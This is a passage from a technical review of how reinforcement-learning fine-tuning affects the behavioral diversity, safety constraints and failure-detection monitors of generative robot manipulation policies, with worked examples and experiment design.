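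The kinds of change tested matter even more than the number of trials. The real robot faced extra objects on the table, a different tabletop and different lighting. The simulated changes included new camera angles, new wording, shifted objects and, in one case, an object that moved during the attempt. None was designed to block the policy's preferred way of doing a task. A different tabletop doesn't prevent any way of pressing a bell, so having an alternative way to press it offers no obvious benefit. A likelier explanation for DRIVE's gains there is that its bonus made the robot practice in a wider range of positions and see the scene from more angles.

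Visual robustness can also improve without any reward for variety. In *What to Ignore, What to React*, Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026) give the policy altered copies of each image during PPO training. An extra loss keeps the policy's actions the same when only the background or irrelevant objects differ, and another term rewards the policy for changing its actions when the target object has moved. On ManiSkill3 tasks with new visual conditions, this method beat ordinary PPO by 16.6 points on π0.5 and 9.1 points on OpenVLA. The sizes of these gains can't be compared with those in the DRIVE tests, which used different tasks, but the gains show that better generalization after fine-tuning is not by itself evidence of more modes.

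Peng and colleagues' approach might also help with blocked routes. A policy that has learned to change its actions when something relevant moves might respond to a box on the left, which would give it the 95% first-attempt success in the table at the start. This is a guess, because they moved only the target object.

### How both findings can be true

Longhini and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning removed most of the routes on several tasks, while Li and colleagues found that it made successes more varied. The two teams measured different things in different situations.

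Average similarity can fall even when a policy loses a route. Suppose successful passes go left 90% of the time, with the same similarities as before (0.9 for passes on the same side and 0.5 for passes on opposite sides). The average over random pairs is about 0.83. If the right-hand route then vanishes and the left-hand passes spread out a little, the average could fall to 0.80. The successes would look more varied although the policy had collapsed to one route. Counting modes would reveal this collapse, which the published similarity curves cannot show.

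The starting points differ too. On the obstacle task, the original policy already succeeded on most of the routes, so it had many successful routes to lose. The VLAs in the DRIVE study initially failed in about half of their attempts. When a policy often fails, its few successes probably come from the easiest movements. As it improves, it also succeeds after a clumsy grasp or a second try, and these rollouts differ from the clean ones. Meanwhile, it fails less often, and because failures take many forms, the rollouts as a whole become more alike.

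The tasks may also matter. Picking up an object and putting it on a plate allows many small variations, but it doesn't force a choice like which way to go around a post. Neither paper used the other's measure. Counting listed modes in DRIVE's policies, or computing similarity among successes on the obstacle task, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measures.

### The experiment that is missing

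None of these studies takes a fine-tuned generative policy, blocks one of its modes for the first time during the test, and compares it with an equally skilled policy that has only one mode. The obstacle task from D3IL or a real arm with a post would be enough to run this comparison.

The policies have to differ only in their range of behaviors. They should start from the same checkpoint, train on the same reward for the same number of attempts, and succeed about equally often on each route they use while that route is open. Otherwise the more varied policy may fail less often because it is more skilled, or more often because it performs its second route poorly.

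Even then, training for variety may improve a policy for reasons unrelated to spare routes. A third condition can separate the two effects by restricting the varied policy to a single route, either by fixing its code or by drawing its starting noise only from the region that produces that route. The policy keeps the same weights but can no longer switch routes. The varied training itself helped if this restricted policy outperforms the one that collapsed during training, and the spare route helped if the unrestricted policy outperforms the restricted one. DRIVE's published results compare only the unrestricted varied policy with an ordinarily trained one, so they can't distinguish these explanations.

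The box should not appear in the demonstrations or the fine-tuning data. Its side should be random, because always blocking the route the narrow policy usually takes would guarantee that the more varied policy does better. Some trials should have no box, and others should have the same box placed where it blocks nothing. If success is lower with the harmless box than with no box, the unfamiliar image is causing some of the failures.

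A tester can check whether a policy uses what it observes by comparing trials in which its cameras show the box with trials in which the box is edited out of the images. If the arm heads for the open side more than half the time on its first attempt, and only when the box is visible, the policy is using the images to choose a side. Any successes added only by a second attempt come from retrying. The tester should try the retry both with fresh noise and with an explicit rule to switch sides, and should count collisions separately, because the arithmetic is based on the assumption that a failure does no harm.

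Testing mostly with a blocked route greatly reduces the number of trials needed. If the policies cannot detect the box and get one retry, the left-only policy would succeed in about 50% of blocked trials and the one that chooses sides at random in about 72%. Around 70 trials per policy would usually reveal that difference. If only a fifth of the trials had a blocked route, the expected success rates would be 89.8% and 94.3%, and detecting the difference would take about 560 trials per policy. The trials should be spread over several training runs of each method, because a single run can lose or keep its modes by luck.

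## Judging safety: when fewer behaviors help and when they harm

Judging safety requires a count of harmful events, separate from success rate, that covers both successful and failed attempts. Success rate ranks an arm that swings past a colleague's face and then puts the cube on the plate above one that does no harm but fails its task because it stops in front of an unexpected box.

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that robots with similar success rates can differ widely in safety. Two fine-tuned versions of a simulated household robot picked up objects 91% and 93% of the time, but the first averaged 7.1 safety violations per attempt and the second 0.4. When the team changed the colors in the scene, the second version's success rate fell only to 90%, but its violations rose to 1.8 per attempt.

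### When fewer behaviors are safer

Some demonstrated behaviors should disappear. A person operating an arm by remote control may reach over a colleague's hands because they can see that the colleague is about to move away. The policy learns the reach without that judgment, so removing the reach makes the robot safer.

A narrower policy can also be easier to work beside. Robotics researchers call a motion predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer work out the goal early. If the arm always goes left of the post, a person nearby who knows this can use the space on the right. If it might go either way, the person has to wait for a sign of which side it will take, and that sign comes late if the arm heads straight for the post before turning. This is a reasonable argument for narrowing, but the fine-tuning studies did not measure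 how well bystanders could anticipate the robots' motion.

A third danger is that the arm switches sides partway. Suppose it replans three times on its way to the post and picks a side each time, regardless of its earlier choices. It picks the same side all three times in 25% of attempts if the split is 50/50, and in 73% if the split is 90/10. The real risk of switching is usually lower, because moving left first makes left more likely at the next step.

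However, a policy can be predictable and commit to one route without losing the other. A program could choose a side once per attempt and keep to it, as BMD does with its codes, or always choose the left unless something blocks it. The colleague would then see a predictable arm that still has a second route, though this works only if both routes are safe to keep.

### Why a KL penalty keeps dangerous behavior

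The KL penalty protects a dangerous mode in the same way as a useful one. Suppose the reference policy swings toward the colleague in 20% of episodes, and fine-tuning subtracts 1 from the reward for each swing. At $\beta=0.2$, the best policy under reverse KL still swings with probability

$$\frac{0.2\,e^{-1/0.2}}{0.8+0.2\,e^{-1/0.2}}\approx0.0017,$$

or about 17 times in 10,000 episodes. An arm that makes 500 attempts a day would do it almost daily. If the swing also saves time and earns an extra 0.3 for speed, the rate rises to 75 in 10,000. Each further tenfold reduction costs another $0.2\log10\approx0.46$ points of penalty.

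It may be better to delete the swings from the demonstrations and retrain the reference policy first, so that the reverse KL penalty discourages fine-tuning from bringing them back. The team still has to test the new reference policy for swings, because a network can produce movements that its training data no longer contain.

### Setting a limit instead of a price

With a fixed penalty, the team chooses how heavily to penalize harm and finds out afterwards how much harm remains. Constrained fine-tuning sets the acceptable amount first, then maximizes expected reward subject to $\mathbb{E}[C_i]\le b_i$, where $C_i$ measures the violations of type $i$ in an episode and $b_i$ is their limit. Training subtracts $\lambda_iC_i$ from the reward. After each batch, it adjusts the multiplier $\lambda_i$ as LP-DS does for its limit on noise shifts, raising it while violations exceed the limit and lowering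 it when they fall below. In the example with the swing, a limit of one in 10,000 would bring $\lambda$ to about 1.56 if the KL penalty stayed in place.

Such a strict limit is hard to enforce from samples. If a swing happens once in 10,000 episodes on average, about 90% of 1,000-episode batches contain none, so the multiplier keeps falling until one occurs. Such constraints work better for reducing common violations than for certifying that a rare one has been eliminated.

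SafeVLA applies the method to a robot that finds, picks up and fetches objects in simulated homes. Each violation costs 1. The rules cover getting stuck in corners, hitting obstacles that have gone out of view, damaging fragile items near the target, knocking down precariously placed objects and touching dangerous equipment. The limit was 20% of the cost that ordinary reinforcement learning had settled at. These are success rates and average violations per episode:

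| Task | Reward for the task only | Fixed penalty for violations | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, 12.4 | 75.0%, 4.8 | 86.5%, 1.9 |
| Pick it up | 91.2%, 7.1 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 92.8%, 0.4 |
| Find and fetch it | 60.5%, 43.4 | 45.0%, 18.2 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

Total violations fell by 84% and average success rose by about three percentage points compared with training on the task reward alone. When unfamiliar goals and instructions made nearly every attempt fail, the robot averaged 2.2 violations, compared with 71.7 for the robot trained only on the task.

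Eight violations per fetching attempt is still a lot, and the limit is based on the baseline's record, not on an acceptable level of harm. Contact with a person would need its own constraint with a far lower limit. The training scenes also have to trigger the behavior the team wants to remove. The object-finding robot averaged 5.0 violations instead of 1.9 when the team trained it in single rooms without the special hazards, and its success rate fell to 64.5%.

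Training that provokes safety violations is dangerous on a physical robot, as *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) points out, so it mostly happens in simulation. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a video model to predict the safety costs of actions during training.

### Separating recovery from reward

Tayal and Nambi (2026) argue in *ShieldVLA* that subtracting a safety penalty everywhere can make the robot timid even where there is no danger. They train a safety critic to estimate the lowest safety margin the robot will reach if it takes an action and then behaves as safely as possible. A negative value means that no later action can prevent a violation. Where the critic rates the policy's action as safe, they train the policy on the task reward alone. Elsewhere, they drop the task reward and train the policy toward actions with a higher safety value.

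The margins come from a vision-language model that scores camera images on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is. Across five simulated environments, ShieldVLA completed 50% of episodes without a violation, compared with 37% for SafeVLA. Its safety cost was about 47% lower on average in the per-environment results (the abstract gives 57%). In the task most like the post example, an arm reaching past an upright cylinder, 45% of episodes were successful and free of violations, up from 34%.

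This success measure counts a harmless failure and a collision as equally bad, so it cannot replace the separate safety cost. In the cylinder task, a version of ShieldVLA trained on a simple collision signal had a lower safety cost than the full method (1.2 versus 3.5) but succeeded only 25% of the time. The better choice depends on how much harm a collision would cause.

ShieldVLA could misjudge a diffusion or flow policy with several routes because it checks the policy's average action. If the arm can pass the post on either side, that average leads into the post, and the critic could report danger although both routes are safe. Scoring individual samples would avoid this, but Tayal and Nambi did not test that version. SafeVLA's robot chooses from a fixed list of actions, so its results don't show how diffusion or flow policies would behave. Neither study checked which behavioral modes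 survived.

*VLSA* (2025) argues that training is not enough to enforce limits the robot must never cross, because the robot's behavior still depends on a model's probabilistic outputs. It proposes a layer that enforces explicit constraints while the robot runs. Such a layer can stop only what its sensors and rules cover, but it doesn't require the policy to have unlearned the dangerous movement.

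### Losing the fallback

A safety layer is also a reason to keep more than one route. If the layer blocks the left side because someone's hand is there, an arm that can only go left has to stop, but one that can also go right can still finish the task. Stopping may be harmful if the arm is holding a pan of hot oil rather than a cube.

The second route helps here only because the layer detects the hand before the robot touches it. Detecting the hand by touch would be too late to prevent harm.

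### How disagreement warns of failure

Several monitors for generative policies look for disagreement among the movements that a policy proposes. Narrowing may weaken this signal.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, built a monitor called Sentinel that compares successive plans. A policy usually executes only part of an action chunk before planning again, so the old and new chunks overlap in time. Sentinel works as follows:

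1. At each planning step, draw a batch of chunks from the policy.
2. Measure the statistical distance between the old and new batches over the actions they share.
3. Add up these distances during the attempt.
4. Raise an alarm when the total exceeds the level that 95% of successful practice attempts stayed below.

On a simulated task of closing a box, this comparison caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 6% of successful attempts. But it caught only 44% of failures in tests designed to make policies fail consistently. Sentinel therefore adds a vision-language model that watches the video and judges whether the task is progressing, which raised detection in those tests to 93%. The model took 14 seconds on average to answer, so it can catch a stalled robot but is too slow to catch a sudden swing.

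Comparing the distributions of successive batches can miss some kinds of wavering. If the policy is split 50/50 between left and right at every planning step, the batches look alike, although the arm may keep changing sides. The distance between batches then jumps when the policy commits to the left and stops wavering.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sentinel's score often rises when a policy chooses between modes. The paper's monitor, FIPER, instead measures how scattered the samples are at a single moment, by sorting the sampled positions into bins and computing their entropy. Two tight groups, one on each side of the post, have an entropy of $\log2\approx0.69$ however far apart they are, while samples spread evenly over eight bins have $\log8\approx2.08$. Variance grows with the distance between the groups,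 so a monitor that used it would mistake a clear choice between two routes for confusion.

FIPER raises an alarm only if both the samples are scattered and the camera images look unfamiliar. Across three simulated and two real tasks, its accuracy was 78%, weighting failures and successes equally, versus 68% for Sentinel's plan comparison. FIPER caught 91% of failures but raised an alarm in 35% of successful attempts.

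### Why a collapsed policy may look confident

Suppose fine-tuning has left the arm with only the left-hand route, and a box now blocks it. If every noise sample still produces a left pass, the samples will match each other, and so will successive plans. Sentinel's comparison would then raise no alarm, and neither would FIPER, even if its image check flagged the scene as new. This follows from how the monitors work, but nobody has tested it on a collapsed policy. The closest evidence comes from familiar states, where some of the collapsed Push-T networks that Zhang and colleagues trained produced essentially the same action chunk from every noise sample.

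Models that answer questions about images raise a similar concern. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning tends to narrow their outputs and lower their entropy, which may make them overconfident.

A detector can still work when a policy has fewer modes. A policy with one route can have tightly grouped samples in familiar states and scattered ones elsewhere, and a threshold recalibrated on the policy's own successful attempts could detect that difference. The signal disappears only if the samples stay grouped in unfamiliar states too. FIPER would then have to rely on its image check, which was 67% accurate when Römer and colleagues used it alone.

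A different kind of detector keeps the noise fixed and estimates how much the action would change if the network's weights were slightly different but fit the training data about equally well. A large change suggests that the data did not determine what to do. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li et al., 2026) estimates this from a single trained policy by tracking how uncertainty about its last layer spreads through the flow. On nine simulated tasks with π0.5, the better version of the method was 79% accurate. It does not rely on differences between noise samples, so it might still work after a collapse. However, it took 1.85 seconds per decision, and every alternative timed in the paper took at least half a second. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also compares actions under small changes to the weights.

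All the policies in the Sentinel, FIPER and Saavedra-Ruiz tests had learned from demonstrations. Römer and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) tests detectors on fine-tuned VLAs, in six real tasks and in simulation, but "fine-tuned" can mean just further training on demonstrations. Finding out whether training on preferences or rewards weakens the warning would require testing one detector on the same policy before and after that training.

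Even a perfect failure detector would miss some dangers. Sentinel and FIPER learn what is normal from successful attempts, so if some of those attempts include a swing toward the colleague, the detectors treat the swing as normal.

### What to check before deployment

The team should list the harmful modes and measure how often each occurs, in both failed and successful attempts. Rare modes need many attempts to detect. For example, the swing that still occurs 17 times in 10,000 would take about 1,800 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. When the danger is visible in the first chunk, sampling chunks from recorded observations, as in the baseline check, makes a test of this size practical. The observations should include people in different positions, because an average over mostly safe scenes can hide a high rate in one dangerous scene.

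The next check is to block the favored route with a soft obstacle or a dummy. The tester should record whether the arm completes the task, whether it stops, changes sides or keeps pushing, and how hard it hits anything. An arm that always stops gently may be safer than one that usually finds the other route but sometimes forces its way through. The test should use the complete system, including any safety layer and rule for choosing a route.

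Finally, the failure detector needs new thresholds and a new accuracy test after fine-tuning. The thresholds should come from the fine-tuned policy's successful attempts, excluding any harmful ones. Testing the old and new policies in the same unfamiliar scenes, including the blocked route, will show whether fine-tuning has made the detector worse at catching failures. The team should report missed failures and false alarms separately, along with how much time each alarm leaves to stop the robot. Small tests give imprecise estimates. For example, in Agia and colleagues' test on a real robot, the plan comparison caught eight of ten failures, which is compatible with a true detection rate from about 44% to 97%.
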